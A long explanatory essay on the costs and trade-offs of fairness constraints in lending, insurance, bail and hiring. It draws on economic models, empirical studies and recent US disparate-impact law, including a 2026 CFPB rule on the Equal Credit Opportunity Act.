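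Suppose lenders lose $800 on each default, and competition forces them to charge just enough to break even. The default rate is 5% among people without Q, so each one who repays has to pay $42. Among people with Q the rate is 20%, so each one who repays has to pay $200. The numbers of borrowers below are invented, but the prices follow from them.

| | Price | Borrowers without Q | Borrowers with Q | Defaults | Price needed to break even |
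|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | $42 and $200 | 400 | 100 | 40 | $42 and $200 |
| Ban, same borrowers | $70 | 400 | 100 | 40 | $70 |
| Borrowers react to $70 | $70 | 340 | 260 | 69 | $104 |
| Borrowers react to $104 | $104 | 280 | 220 | 58 | $105 |

The price settles at about $105. Lenders still break even, so the ban costs them nothing. The 280 remaining borrowers without Q pay $63 more than before, and another 120 have stopped borrowing. Those 120 would have paid the full cost of lending to them, so their lost loans are a net loss, not just a transfer. People with Q pay $95 less, and 120 more of them borrow, although 24 of those will default.

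The outcome depends on how readily people leave. The price would stay at $70 if nobody changed their behaviour, but it would return to $200 if everyone without Q left, and the ban would then help nobody. jefftk mentions this second extreme, but it isn't inevitable.

Adverse selection happens in real markets. Finkelstein and Poterba (2004), in *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, studied British annuities, which turn a person's savings into an income for life. Buyers' death rates varied with the features of the annuity they chose, such as whether it could pay their estate. This suggests that buyers knew something about their own life expectancy that insurers didn't. However, Einav, Finkelstein and Schrimpf (2007), in *The Welfare Cost of Asymmetric Information*, show that researchers can't estimate the harm from adverse selection just by detecting it. They also need a model of how people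 choose between contracts.

### Unisex annuities and car insurance

Women live longer than men on average, so an insurer that considers sex pays a woman less each year for the same savings. Oxera (2010), in a report published by the British insurers' association, gives figures for 65-year-old non-smokers with £100,000 to spend. A man could get £6,510 a year and a woman £6,111. Over an average lifetime, though, the woman would collect about £122,000 and the man about £113,000. Which sex appears worse off therefore depends on whether one compares annual payments or lifetime totals.

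Charging men and women the same price for annuities moves money from men to women. Finkelstein, Poterba and Rothschild (2009) estimated the amount in *Redistribution by insurance market regulation*, using a model fitted to data on British annuity buyers. In most versions of the model, a ban on sex-based prices cost men the equivalent of at least 3% of their retirement wealth.

An insurer banned from asking about sex can still design annuities for people who expect to die early, for example by paying more in the first years and less later. Such contracts would appeal to more men than women. In Finkelstein and colleagues' model, changes to the contracts on offer undid up to half of the redistribution that a ban would achieve if every annuity had a fixed form. They found only small losses of efficiency, but British savers at the time had to buy an annuity. They warn that the losses could be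 substantial where people can choose not to buy.

The European Union later imposed such a ban on all new insurance contracts. The European Court of Justice ruled in the Test-Achats case in March 2011 that insurers could not go on setting different prices for men and women, and the ruling took effect on 21 December 2012. Uswitch (2013), a British price-comparison firm, compared car insurance quotes for more than 20,000 drivers before and after that date:

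| | Change in average premium |
|---|---|
| Women | +8% |
| Men | −6% |
| Women aged 17 and 18 | +50% |

The gap between men and women narrowed from 14% to 2%. In annuities the ban favours women, but in car insurance it made women pay more, the youngest by far the most. These figures come from a single month, and something else may have changed prices at the same time. The Irish government told parliament that the ban's exact effect on premiums was difficult to determine (Oireachtas, 2014).

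Drivers as a whole may also have paid more. *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?* (Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler, 2014) reviews research on Belgium and the Netherlands, where the common price of car insurance for men and women was higher than the weighted average of their separate prices. Insurers may have been covering the cost of new pricing systems, or protecting themselves because they didn't know who would buy at the new price. Either reason for charging more could fade with time.

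Aseervatham and colleagues also used a German insurer's contracts from 2011 to simulate what happens when an insurer drops sex from its pricing formula. Men's cars in the data averaged 84 kilowatts and women's 68, so engine power can act as a proxy for sex. They compared the resulting prices with those from Pope and Sydnor's method, which keeps other variables from acting as proxies. The two sets of prices were nearly the same for most ages, but differed noticeably for young and old drivers, and most of all for young women. At least in this market, dropping the variable therefore achieved most of what a regulator would want.

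German drivers have to buy liability insurance, just as British savers had to buy annuities. Both markets therefore show who bears the cost of charging everyone the same price, but they are poor tests of how many people would leave if they could. Borrowers can much more easily turn down a loan if they dislike its price, so adverse selection could do more damage in lending.

### The cost of equal detention rates

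The best-known estimate for a court comes from Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. They used records of 3,377 black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida, which ProPublica had studied. They trained a model to predict, without using race, who would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. Then they worked out which 30% of defendants a court should detain to prevent the most violent crime.

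If the court applied one risk threshold to everyone, it would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues then imposed three fairness constraints, one at a time, while still detaining 30% overall. In the results, "low-risk" defendants are those whom a court concerned only with public safety would have released.

| What has to be equal for black and white defendants | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low risk |
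|---|---|---|
| Detention rate | 9% | 17% |
| Detention rate among people who would not commit a violent crime | 7% | 14% |
| Detention rate among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 4% | 10% |

Because the number of detainees stays the same, the court has to detain one more white defendant for each additional black defendant it releases. To equalize detention rates, it detains 30% of each group, which raises the white rate by 12 percentage points. The constraint harms the additional white defendants, who lose their freedom, and the victims of the additional crimes. It benefits the black defendants whom the court now releases.

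The court could instead equalise the rates by releasing more black defendants without detaining anyone new. That would spare the white defendants but probably lead to more crime. The 9% estimate therefore depends on both the fairness constraint and the choice to keep the number of detainees fixed.

The study is nearly a decade old, and its model was a simple regression with few inputs. Its percentages describe that model in one county, and a better model could raise or lower them. But unless the groups happen to have similar risks, the safest rule will still differ from one that requires equality between them.

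### Accuracy about the wrong outcome

In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) objects that estimates like these measure how well a model predicts arrests, when it should predict crimes. Suppose 20% of each group reoffends, and the police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 40% in the other. A model that predicts arrests accurately will give the groups average risks of 16% and 8%. Equalizing the two averages makes the model worse at predicting arrests but removes a difference that doesn't exist in the reoffending rates.

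Cofone and Warut Khern-am-nuai tested a constraint on COMPAS data in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. They trained an ordinary model and a second one that had to call black and other defendants high risk at almost the same rate. Measured against the data, the second model was 31% less accurate for black defendants and 4.5% less accurate for everyone else. Its mistakes also changed:

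| | Ordinary model | Constrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants wrongly called high risk | 63 | 2 |
| Black defendants wrongly called low risk | 107 | 250 |
| Others wrongly called high risk | 27 | 1 |
| Others wrongly called low risk | 124 | 171 |

The constrained model seems to have reached equality largely by calling very few people high risk. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that this may be less dangerous than it looks, because many of the people wrongly called low risk may only have been arrested for something minor, not for hurting somebody. They cite survey data in which black people make up an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests.

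Racial bias in arrests is a good reason to distrust a cost calculated from arrests of every kind. It doesn't establish that the constrained model predicts crime better, because nobody has a record of the crimes that led to no arrest. Cofone acknowledges that a fairness adjustment could correct too much or too little. Bias is less of a concern for the estimates by Corbett-Davies and colleagues because they count only arrests for violent crime, though the 2026 article cites evidence of racial bias in those arrests too.

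Cofone names three conditions that all have to hold before fairness necessarily reduces accuracy:

- The definition of fairness doesn't itself refer to accuracy.
- The target closely tracks what the decision-maker wants to know.
- The target isn't biased.

The conditions about the target are persuasive, but the one about definitions isn't. Cofone argues that a rule requiring equal error rates can't conflict with accuracy because it is a rule about accuracy. But a developer can meet such a rule by increasing errors for the group that had fewer. The second constraint in the bail study equalises an error rate, and it still raised violent crime by an estimated 7%.

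The strength of the objection therefore varies from one use to another. It is weak for the lender with two districts, which cares about repayment and has good records of it. The $500 it loses for each extra point of approval in group B is a real cost. But the objection is strong when a model learns to copy past decisions, as in a mortgage study that Khern-am-nuai conducted with Leying Zou and that the 2026 article summarises. Their model learned from American applications in 2019 which ones lenders had approved. A constraint then cut the gap in approval rates between black and other applicants from 17.4 percentage points to 1.5:

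| | Before the constraint | After the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 4,722 | 12,494 |
| Other applicants approved | 148,611 | 157,679 |

Overall accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points, and the false positive rate rose by 362%. The article describes this as a cost to the lender. But a false positive here is an application that the model approved and a past lender had refused. The figure doesn't measure how many of these applicants would have failed to repay, so the lender's true cost could be far smaller than it suggests.

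### Programmes that lost almost no accuracy

Other estimates are close to zero even though researchers accepted the target. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes with too few places for everyone who might need help. The first three came from their work with public agencies, and the fourth used public data:

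- A Kansas county offered mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
- San Jose in California chose which apartment buildings to inspect for serious safety violations.
- El Salvador's education ministry looked for the 10,000 students in one region who were most likely to drop out.
- A hypothetical service would help 1,000 teachers whose online appeals for classroom money were likely to fail.

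The researchers measured accuracy as the share of chosen cases that turned out to need help. They considered a model fair if people in need had the same chance of being chosen in each group. Without a fairness constraint, white people in need in Kansas were 50% more likely to be chosen than others in need, and the disparity between groups in El Salvador reached 250%.

Rodolfa and colleagues then gave each group its own cut-off, keeping the number of places the same, and tested the cut-offs on later data. The disparities shrank substantially. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in all four programmes.

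They suggest that scarcity explains much of this. When places are few, the people just above and just below the cut-off are likely to be in similar need. Suppose a programme with 500 places replaces 50 people who each have a 50% chance of needing help with 50 who have a 48% chance. On average it makes one fewer correct choice, so its accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points. The difference is much larger for the lender, because the next applicants after district 1's have a default risk of 25% instead of 10%.

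An example by the blogger Stucchio (2016) also shows why closing a modest gap can be cheap. In his invented data, black students make up a quarter of the population and earn college grades about 0.3 points lower on his scale. The model predicts this correctly. To equalise the average predictions, an analyst could add 0.3 to the prediction for every black student, which Stucchio says would increase the squared error significantly. The increase is easy to calculate:

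added squared error = group's share of the population × gap² = 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.0225

Random variation in grades already contributes a squared error of about 1, so closing the gap raises the total by only about 2%. But the added error grows with the square of the gap, so closing a gap three times as large would add nine times as much.

Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses where a programme has places for more people, or where a model predicts much less accurately for one group than for another. The bail study, in which 30% of defendants were detained, may be an example of the first case. Rodolfa and colleagues used older kinds of model, such as random forests and logistic regression, and they present their results as counterexamples to the belief that fairness must cause large losses, not as a general law.

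Even when a constraint barely changes accuracy, some people lose their places. If the Kansas county reaches more people who aren't white without adding places, it has to reach fewer white people, including some who needed help. This may seriously harm the people who lose their places, even though the county itself loses almost nothing.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A developer may be able to reduce a disparity by choosing a different model, without constraining the final decisions. Emily Black and her coauthors, including the legal scholar Pauline Kim, argue in work quoted by Cofone that there are "almost always multiple possible models with equivalent accuracy" for a given problem. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Two models can make the same number of mistakes but about different people.

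Suppose the lender can build either of two models from different records. Either one would identify 250 people in district 2 whose default risk is only 12%, raising the lender's profit from $100,000 to $120,000.

| | Extra loans to group A | Extra loans to group B | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 150 | 100 | 95% | 30% |
| Model 2 | 50 | 200 | 85% | 40% |

Model 2 reduces the gap from 65 points to 45 at no cost to the lender. A lender that looks only at profit has no reason to prefer Model 2, and may never find it if the search stops at the first good model. Black and colleagues think that finding the least discriminatory model is hard, but that developers can nearly always find one that discriminates less than the one they started with. This is a strong argument for requiring developers to look. It also weakens their claim that accuracy made a disparity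 unavoidable, unless they have searched for alternatives.

It is less certain how far searching for a fairer model can reduce disparities. In Kansas, Rodolfa and colleagues compared many models, and every one had a significant disparity until they adjusted its cut-offs, so choosing the fairest would not have been enough. They also tried using whichever model had performed best for each group. This worked poorly for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the population, apparently because a model's good results on such a small group were partly luck. A developer who searches hundreds of models for the smallest gap also risks choosing one whose results were partly luck, and should check it on new data.

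In the lending example, searching for another model costs the lender nothing, but switching to Model 2 means that 100 members of group A don't get loans they would have received under Model 1. They are about as likely to repay as the members of group B who replace them, so it is hard to say that either set of people had a better claim.

### When hiding information backfires

Rules that restrict what a decision-maker may know can hurt the people they are meant to protect. "Ban the box" laws in many parts of the United States stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Suppose an employer wants to avoid people with records and believes that 30% of black applicants and 10% of white applicants have one. If the employer can ask on the form, it can treat black and white applicants without records alike. If it can't, it may use race to guess who has a record. Black applicants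 without records, who make up 70% of black applicants in this example, then lose the chance to prove the guess wrong.

Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr tested the effects of "ban the box" laws, which bar employers from asking about criminal records on job applications, in a field experiment published in 2018. They sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the laws took effect. Among employers that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants before the change and 43% more afterwards. The laws may still help people with records, so the result doesn't prove that they fail overall, but it suggests that black applicants without records bear much of the harm.

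Giving employers more information about applicants can reduce discrimination. jefftk cites a 2014 study by the economist Abigail Wozniak, which found that employers hired more black applicants once they could test for drugs, although many people would expect testing to hurt those applicants. Without tests, employers had been guessing at drug use from race.

In a 2022 simulation with data from a financial technology lender, Stephanie Kelley and colleagues found that forbidding the use of gender, a rule meant to prevent discrimination, substantially increased gender discrimination and slightly reduced the lender's profit. Similarly, an American audit found that a blind model overcharged women relative to their risk, though it undercharged black borrowers.

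These results are evidence mainly against rules that remove information but leave the decision-maker free to act on whatever remains. An employer who has to interview a minimum share of black applicants can't avoid doing so by guessing who has a criminal record. The requirement has drawbacks too, but it doesn't reward the employer for using race to make that guess.

### Unrestricted prediction with redistribution

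Car insurance illustrates the appeal of jefftk's plan, which combines unrestricted prediction with taxes and transfers. A ban on sex-based prices moves money from young women to young men regardless of their incomes. A tax can depend on income, so it can take money from people who can better afford it.

Oxera's *Risk based pricing* (2018) makes a similar case for insurance. It favours leaving firms largely free to set prices and using incentives or safety nets to achieve the outcomes a regulator wants. Safety nets could protect people who face very high prices without driving low-risk customers away.

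Approving 80% of both groups costs the lender with two districts $30,000, because it makes 600 loans in district 2 that lose $50 each on average. A government could instead let the lender keep its original rule, tax away $30,000 of its profit and give $50 to each of the 600 people who would have received those loans. A loan that lets someone repair a car and keep a job may be worth far more to them than $50. But 150 of the 600 would default, and if defaulting harms them enough, the group may be better off with the cash.

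The comparison also makes the transfer look better than it is by assuming that the government knows whom to pay. A tax and benefit system based on income would reach poor people in both groups. It might reduce poverty more, but it wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap between A and B. Taxes can also discourage work or investment, and the comparison should include that lost efficiency.

Banning the use of a risk factor is a kind of redistribution. Finkelstein and colleagues note that Richard Posner called such rules "taxation by regulation" in 1971. They contrast this with economist Jack Hirshleifer's view that, before people know whether they will belong to an expensive group, a common price insures them against that bad luck. Someone who would have bought such insurance has less reason to see a higher price later as a pure loss.

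jefftk's own caveat is the most serious practical objection. When people argue that free prediction plus transfers would be better than a ban, others often go on to abolish the ban without securing the transfers. He therefore doesn't recommend unrestricted prediction unless something also reduces inequality. This matters a great deal in the United States, where, as Narayanan points out, redistribution is unpopular. A lender's approval floor may be a clumsy way to help group B, but group B can't borrow against a benefit that a legislature never passes.

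Even if people receive a transfer, it may not resolve their whole complaint. If a decision is wrong because it does harm, as Lippert-Rasmussen argues, money can make up for at least part of that harm. Suppose the state repaid Amy, the woman whose life insurer charged her more because her partner had abused her. She would no longer lose money because of the abuse, so most of Hellman's worry about compounding an injustice would disappear. But she might have to prove to an official that she had been abused, which a ban on the higher premium would spare her.

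Money is a worse remedy for demeaning treatment. If a restaurant seated black customers at the back and gave them a discount, the discount wouldn't make the seating respectful, and it could make the insult worse by putting a price on it. Courts award money to victims of discrimination, but the award comes with a finding that somebody wronged them, and it doesn't entitle the wrongdoer to continue. If lenders openly charged black borrowers more for being black, a tax that funded payments to those borrowers would leave the practice in place.

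jefftk's alternative is more convincing for the blind lender, whose refused applicants mainly lack money and opportunities. A society could consistently ban open pricing by race at some cost in efficiency, and still rely on taxes to deal with the gaps that remain when lenders judge everyone by the same records.

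## Whether the cost is recovered over time

If nothing else changes, the lender with two districts loses the same $15,000 to its 50% floor every year. The loss is short-term only if something does change. People might invest more in their own skills or finances once they expect to benefit, or the lender might discover that it had misjudged them. Much of the support for these ideas comes from mathematical models, and under some conditions in those models the cost never ends.

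### Less reason to train

In Phelps's model, a worker who gains one unit of skill barely changes the group average, so their expected pay rises only by w, the weight employers give to the test score. Lundberg and Startz (1983), in *Private Discrimination and Social Intervention in Competitive Labor Markets*, showed how this can waste talent. In Fang and Moro's account of the model, two groups have the same ability before training, but tests measure skill less reliably in one, so its members train less and earn less on average.

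Suppose each hour of training adds $10 to what a worker produces, and h hours cost the worker h²/20 dollars. Each hour costs more than the last because it is harder to fit in. The worker then trains for 100 × w hours. If employers are not allowed to consider a worker's group, they must use the same weight for everyone.

| | Weight on test | Hours of training | Extra output | Cost of training | Net gain |
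|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group with perfect tests | 1 | 100 | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| Group with less reliable tests | 2/3 | 67 | $667 | $222 | $444 |
| Both groups under a ban | 0.8 | 80 | $800 | $320 | $480 |

If the groups are equally large, the ban raises the average net gain from $472 to $480 because it shifts training to people for whom another hour costs less. Output falls slightly, but training costs fall by more.

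The gain is small and can easily become a loss. With weights of 0.8 and 0.4, the best common weight would be about 0.53, and the ban would reduce the average net gain from $400 to $391. According to Fang and Moro, Lundberg and Startz warned that their result isn't robust. They argued more generally that when employers have incomplete information, letting them use more of it doesn't necessarily make society better off. Fang and Moro add that a ban can put more people in the wrong jobs if group membership helps employers to place them.

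Under the lender's original model, people in district 2 gain nothing by becoming safer borrowers. Someone there who saves for emergencies still gets a predicted risk of 25% and no loan. If the lender meets the 50% floor by lottery, saving still doesn't help, because it doesn't affect the draw. If the lender used rent records, people would benefit from at least one kind of effort. So the argument from incentives supports judging people on what they do, which may depend more on better data than on a rule about results.

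### Stereotypes that confirm themselves

Arrow's model showed that employers' low expectations of a group can come true. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) ask whether a temporary hiring requirement can permanently break this cycle. In their model, workers from equally able groups decide whether to train, and employers use an imperfect test to decide who gets the better of two jobs.

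These invented numbers fit the simplest version of the model:

- The better job is worth $10,000 to a worker, and the cost of training varies evenly across workers from nothing to $10,000.
- Of trained workers, 40% pass the test and 60% get an unclear result. Of untrained workers, 20% get an unclear result and 80% fail.
- An employer gains $1,000 by giving the job to a trained worker and loses $3,000 by giving it to an untrained one. It therefore accepts unclear results only if at least three-quarters of them come from trained workers.

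Employers who expect members of group W to train will accept those with unclear test results. Training then raises a worker's chance of getting the job from 20% to 100%, which is worth $8,000, so 80% of the group train. Employers who expect few members of group B to train accept only those who clearly pass. Training then raises the chance from zero to 40%, which is worth $4,000, so only 40% train. Trained workers account for 92% of the unclear results in group W but only 67% in group B, so employers' experience confirms both policies.

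Suppose the law requires employers to give the better job to the same share of each group, and group B makes up 5% of workers. Promoting more members of B costs employers less than promoting fewer members of W, so they promote everyone in B with an unclear result and, eventually, three-quarters of those in B who fail. An untrained member of B now has an 80% chance of getting the job, so training is worth only $2,000 and the share of B who train falls to 20%. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. Employers' opinion of group B is now lower but still accurate, and they would return to their old policy as soon as the law ended.

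With slightly different numbers, the same law succeeds. If the job is worth $6,000 and a trained worker earns the employer $1,500, the share of group B that trains rises from 24% to 48%, the same as in group W. Employers then have no reason to treat the groups differently, even if the law is repealed.

The outcome depends on whether lowering the standard for a group leads more of its members to get the better job, once workers have adjusted their training. If it always does, the same share of each group can get the job only when both groups face the same standard, and then they train equally. But a lower standard can discourage so much training that fewer people get the job. The shares can then be equal even when the standards differ, and the stereotype can survive.

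Coate and Loury offer a rule of thumb. A hiring requirement will end stereotypes if the test reveals little about who has trained, or if training costs the average worker more than the most it can be worth. Training costs an average of $5,000 in both examples. In the first, it is worth up to $8,000, so the rule does not guarantee that the requirement will work. In the second, it is worth at most $4,800, so the requirement works.

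They generally prefer to pay disadvantaged workers a bonus for getting the better job, because this makes training more attractive whatever standard employers set. Paying employers to promote these workers can backfire in the same way as the hiring requirement. But if employers never give anyone in the group the better job, a bonus is useless because no worker expects to receive it. A hiring requirement may then be the only way to make progress.

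The evidence on these mechanisms is mixed. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, created statistical discrimination in a laboratory labour market and then paid firms to hire from the disadvantaged group. The subsidies practically eliminated discrimination, whatever their size or duration. But the cost is temporary only if firms keep hiring from that group after the payments stop. Fang and Moro mention a field experiment with schoolchildren which suggests that favouring the weaker side in a contest can raise total output, though the experiment concerned effort in a contest, not years of investment in skills.

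Moro also fitted a model of self-confirming beliefs to American survey data. He found that a worse equilibrium for black workers did not add to wage inequality in the late twentieth century. The economist Derek Neal found that schooling and higher test scores raised pay more for minority workers than for others, and took this as evidence against the idea that minority workers have less reason to invest. Fang and Moro reply that the theory concerns investments that researchers can't observe, such as how hard someone studies. This is a fair reply, but it makes the theory hard to test.

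### Learning from loans the lender would have refused

A lender learns from its losses when it has been too generous, but it doesn't find out when it has been too strict, because the people it refuses never get the chance to repay. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose the default rate in district 2 has fallen to 15% since the lender last lent there. Each loan would now earn $50 on average, so by refusing everyone the lender misses out on $50,000 a year. A 50% floor would expose the mistake, because about 45 of the 300 extra borrowers would default when the lender expected 75, and chance could hardly explain the difference.

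But if the true rate is still 25%, the lender has paid $15,000 to confirm what it believed, and would learn little by paying again next year. It could have learned nearly as much from 100 randomly chosen loans for $5,000. Uncertainty about the rate is therefore a better reason for occasional trials than for a permanent floor. Trials are harder to justify in other settings. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives the example of deciding bail by flipping a coin.

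The lender also learns about individuals from their repayments, but slowly. Without rent records, it can't tell which people in district 2 have a 12% risk and which have a 38% risk. Someone who repays once probably belongs to the safer half, but their expected risk falls only from 25% to about 23%. It falls below 20% only after three repayments.

### What the extra loans do to credit scores

About 150 of the 600 extra loans that equalise approval at 80% end in default, which damages the borrowers' own credit.

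Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, analyse how lending constraints change a group's average credit score. In their model, repaying raises a borrower's score, defaulting lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. At default risk p, the expected change from a loan is:

(1 − p) × points gained by repaying − p × points lost by defaulting

Suppose repaying adds 50 points. The effect on group B then depends on how much a default costs:

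| Points lost by defaulting | Average change per extra loan | Group B's average change, original rule | Group B's average change, equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +12.5 | +7 | +14.5 |
| 150 | 0 | +6 | +6 |
| 200 | −12.5 | +5 | −2.5 |

So equal approval can double group B's improvement, add nothing to it, or turn it into a decline. If a default lowered a borrower's score by about 185 points, the group's average would not change.

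A borrower's score has a break-even point, as the lender's profit does. If a default lowers the score by 100 points, a loan raises the expected score of anyone whose risk of default is below 33%. If a default lowers it by 200 points, the limit is 20%, the same as the lender's. Loans beyond the profitable ones help only people whose risk lies between the lender's limit and the borrower's. Liu and colleagues assume that the lender's limit is at least as strict as the borrower's, because a bank risks the whole loan to earn the interest. Under that assumption, lending purely for profit never lowers a group's average score, though it may miss chances to raise it.

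"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" proves that requiring a bank to approve loans at equal rates across groups can raise, lower or leave unchanged the protected group's average credit score. The same is true of requiring equal approval rates among people who would repay. Decline is a particular risk when the protected group is small, because the most profitable way to comply is then to lend much more to that group and keep lending to everyone else. The second requirement is sometimes safer, but it can also make a bank lend less to the protected group than it would if it were only maximizing profit.

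Constraints work better if the bank has underestimated the group's scores, because it was then refusing people whom a loan would have helped. Liu and colleagues also suggest the more direct approach of choosing the loans that most improve the group's average score within a limit on lost profit. This would favour lending in district 2 as far as that limit allows if a default lowers the borrower's score by 100 points, but no lending there if it lowers the score by 200.

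These results cover a single round of lending. Liu and colleagues also ran simulations with real credit scores from 2003, but they had to assume how loans would change those scores. They didn't follow borrowers whose lender had adopted a constraint.

### When the lender gets its money back

Even if borrowers' scores improve, the lender recovers its loss only if later loans to them are profitable. Valdrighi and colleagues work out when a fairer policy also costs the lender less once scores have changed. They consider applicants from the disadvantaged group who are exactly at the lender's break-even point. If accepting them makes them cheaper for the lender, on average, than refusing them would, giving fairness little or no weight is a mistake, because some fairer policy would later be at least as good for both the lender and the group, and better for one of them.

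This holds when fairness means helping the worse-off group. If fairness means equality, the lender may also refuse more people from the other group, and its later gains have to outweigh what it loses by refusing them.

The comparison begins after scores have changed, so it leaves out the loss on the first loans. Suppose the lender approves 80% of both groups for two years, and repaying a loan lowers a borrower's risk from 25% to 15%. In the second year, the lender lends again to the 450 members of group B in district 2 who repaid, and replaces the 150 who defaulted with new borrowers from group B. It earns $22,500 on the repeat borrowers and loses $7,500 on the new ones, for a net gain of $15,000, which recovers half of its $30,000 first-year loss. But if repaying lowers the risk only to 22%, the lender loses another $16,500 in the second year.

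The lender can also appear to do better because borrowers are doing worse. Valdrighi and colleagues show that this can happen when the lender counts wrongly refused applicants as errors. A borrower whose score falls sharply after a default is easier to refuse correctly next time, so the lender makes fewer errors.

When they applied their model to American credit scores, policies that gave fairness only a small weight did do worse than fairer ones. But they too assumed the effects of repaying and defaulting, so their result shows that a lender could recover its costs, not that any lender has.

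### Profiling and the total amount of crime

Estimates of what is lost by restricting profiling usually assume that nobody changes their behaviour. In *The Logic of Profiling*, Staddon imagines a population of 10,000. The majority group has 9,000 people, 10% of them offenders, and the minority group has 1,000, 60% of them offenders. Police can stop 1,000 people. They catch 150 offenders if they stop people regardless of group and 600 if they stop only the minority, so a ban on profiling seems to let 450 offenders escape.

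The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt objects in his 2007 book *Against Prediction* that police are supposed to reduce crime, not maximise successful searches. According to Shalizi's explanation of the argument in *Harcourt contra divinationem*, police who pay more attention to the minority have less time for the majority, whose members then run less risk if they break the law.

Suppose profiling reduces offending in Staddon's minority from 60% to 50%, while offending in the majority, whom police no longer stop, rises from 10% to 12%. Police now catch 500 offenders instead of 150, but the total number of offenders rises from 1,500 to 1,580. This can happen because the majority is much larger. The total is more likely to rise if the minority's offending has a low elasticity, meaning that it responds little to policing, perhaps because people in the minority have few legal ways to earn a living.

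Profiling can also leave police with misleading records. Staddon notes that if police stop only the minority, they can't tell whether offending in the majority has changed. He proposes stopping equal numbers of innocent people from each group, 277 from each in his example, which would still catch 446 offenders. But those stopped would include 69% of the innocent people in the minority and only 3% of those in the majority. Heavier policing also uncovers more crime, which can seem to justify even more policing. Liu and colleagues cite research on this feedback loop.

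Harcourt's argument is a proof about a model, and its conclusion depends on how people respond. If offending in the minority had fallen to 40%, profiling would have reduced the number of offenders to 1,480. Shalizi wrote in 2007 that nobody knew the real elasticities, and concluded that there was no reason to think profiling helped in any controversial case. Without those elasticities, Harcourt's model can't establish that a ban would reduce crime either.

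## How law and public bodies set the commitment

Lawmakers impose constraints without knowing how people will respond or whether anyone will recover the cost. Some constraints limit what a decision-maker may consider, while others make it answerable for how its decisions affect different groups. The lender with two districts obeys any rule against considering group membership, because its model doesn't use it. If the lender were also answerable for outcomes, it would have to explain why it approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

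### Two American tests that can conflict

In US law, the ban on disparate treatment mainly restricts the inputs to a decision. A lender breaks it by pricing loans according to race, or by deliberately using districts as a substitute for race.

Disparate impact law imposes a duty about outcomes, but it doesn't require them to be equal. Typically, a plaintiff first shows that a neutral policy puts a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage. The company can then defend the policy by showing that it serves a legitimate need. The plaintiff can still win by identifying another policy that would meet the same need with less harm.

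The lender could defend its use of districts by pointing out that they predict default equally well in both groups. But if it could buy rent records that would raise both its profit and group B's approval rate, a plaintiff could reasonably ask why it hadn't bought them. Once the lender uses those records, it may be able to justify the 30-point gap that remains.

The two tests conflict when the best way to improve an outcome is to use the protected attribute. In the audit by Coots and colleagues, for example, the model that stopped overestimating women's risk used gender and race, which fair lending law forbids. Gillis argues that regulators should test a lender's outcomes instead of restricting its inputs.

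How serious the conflict is depends on when the lender uses group membership:

| Use of group membership | Example | Does a person's own group affect their decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Comparing approval rates of 80% and 20% | No |
| Training | Fitting a model with the group included, then giving everyone the average value | No, though it changes the weights on other variables |
| Deciding | Approving extra members of group B to meet a 50% floor | Yes |

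A lender can still measure its results and repair its model if the law forbids only using group membership to make decisions, but if the law also forbids testing, the lender can't find out that it has a 60-point gap.

### The federal retreat from duties about outcomes

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. But an executive order can't repeal a statute. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under federal laws on employment, housing and age discrimination at work, and private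 plaintiffs can still bring them.

For credit, however, the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 allows disparate-impact claims. For nearly 50 years, the regulation that implements the Act referred to an "effects test", meaning disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator now responsible for the regulation, removed the test in a rule published on 22 April 2026. The regulation now states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability.

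The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bases the change mainly on the wording of the Act. Employment law covers actions that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and housing law covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The CFPB reads these phrases as references to effects and finds no similar phrase in the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other attributes. Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a creditor's practices. Two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under the Act, and two more have assumed that it allows them.

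The most difficult precedent for the CFPB is a section of the housing law that covers property transactions, including home loans. It forbids discrimination "because of" race and does not mention effects, yet the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. The CFPB replies that the same section exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race. That exemption would be pointless if the section covered only deliberate discrimination, and the credit law has nothing like it. The difference is real, but the CFPB acknowledges that the Court explained little of its ruling on this section, so other judges may not find the difference decisive.

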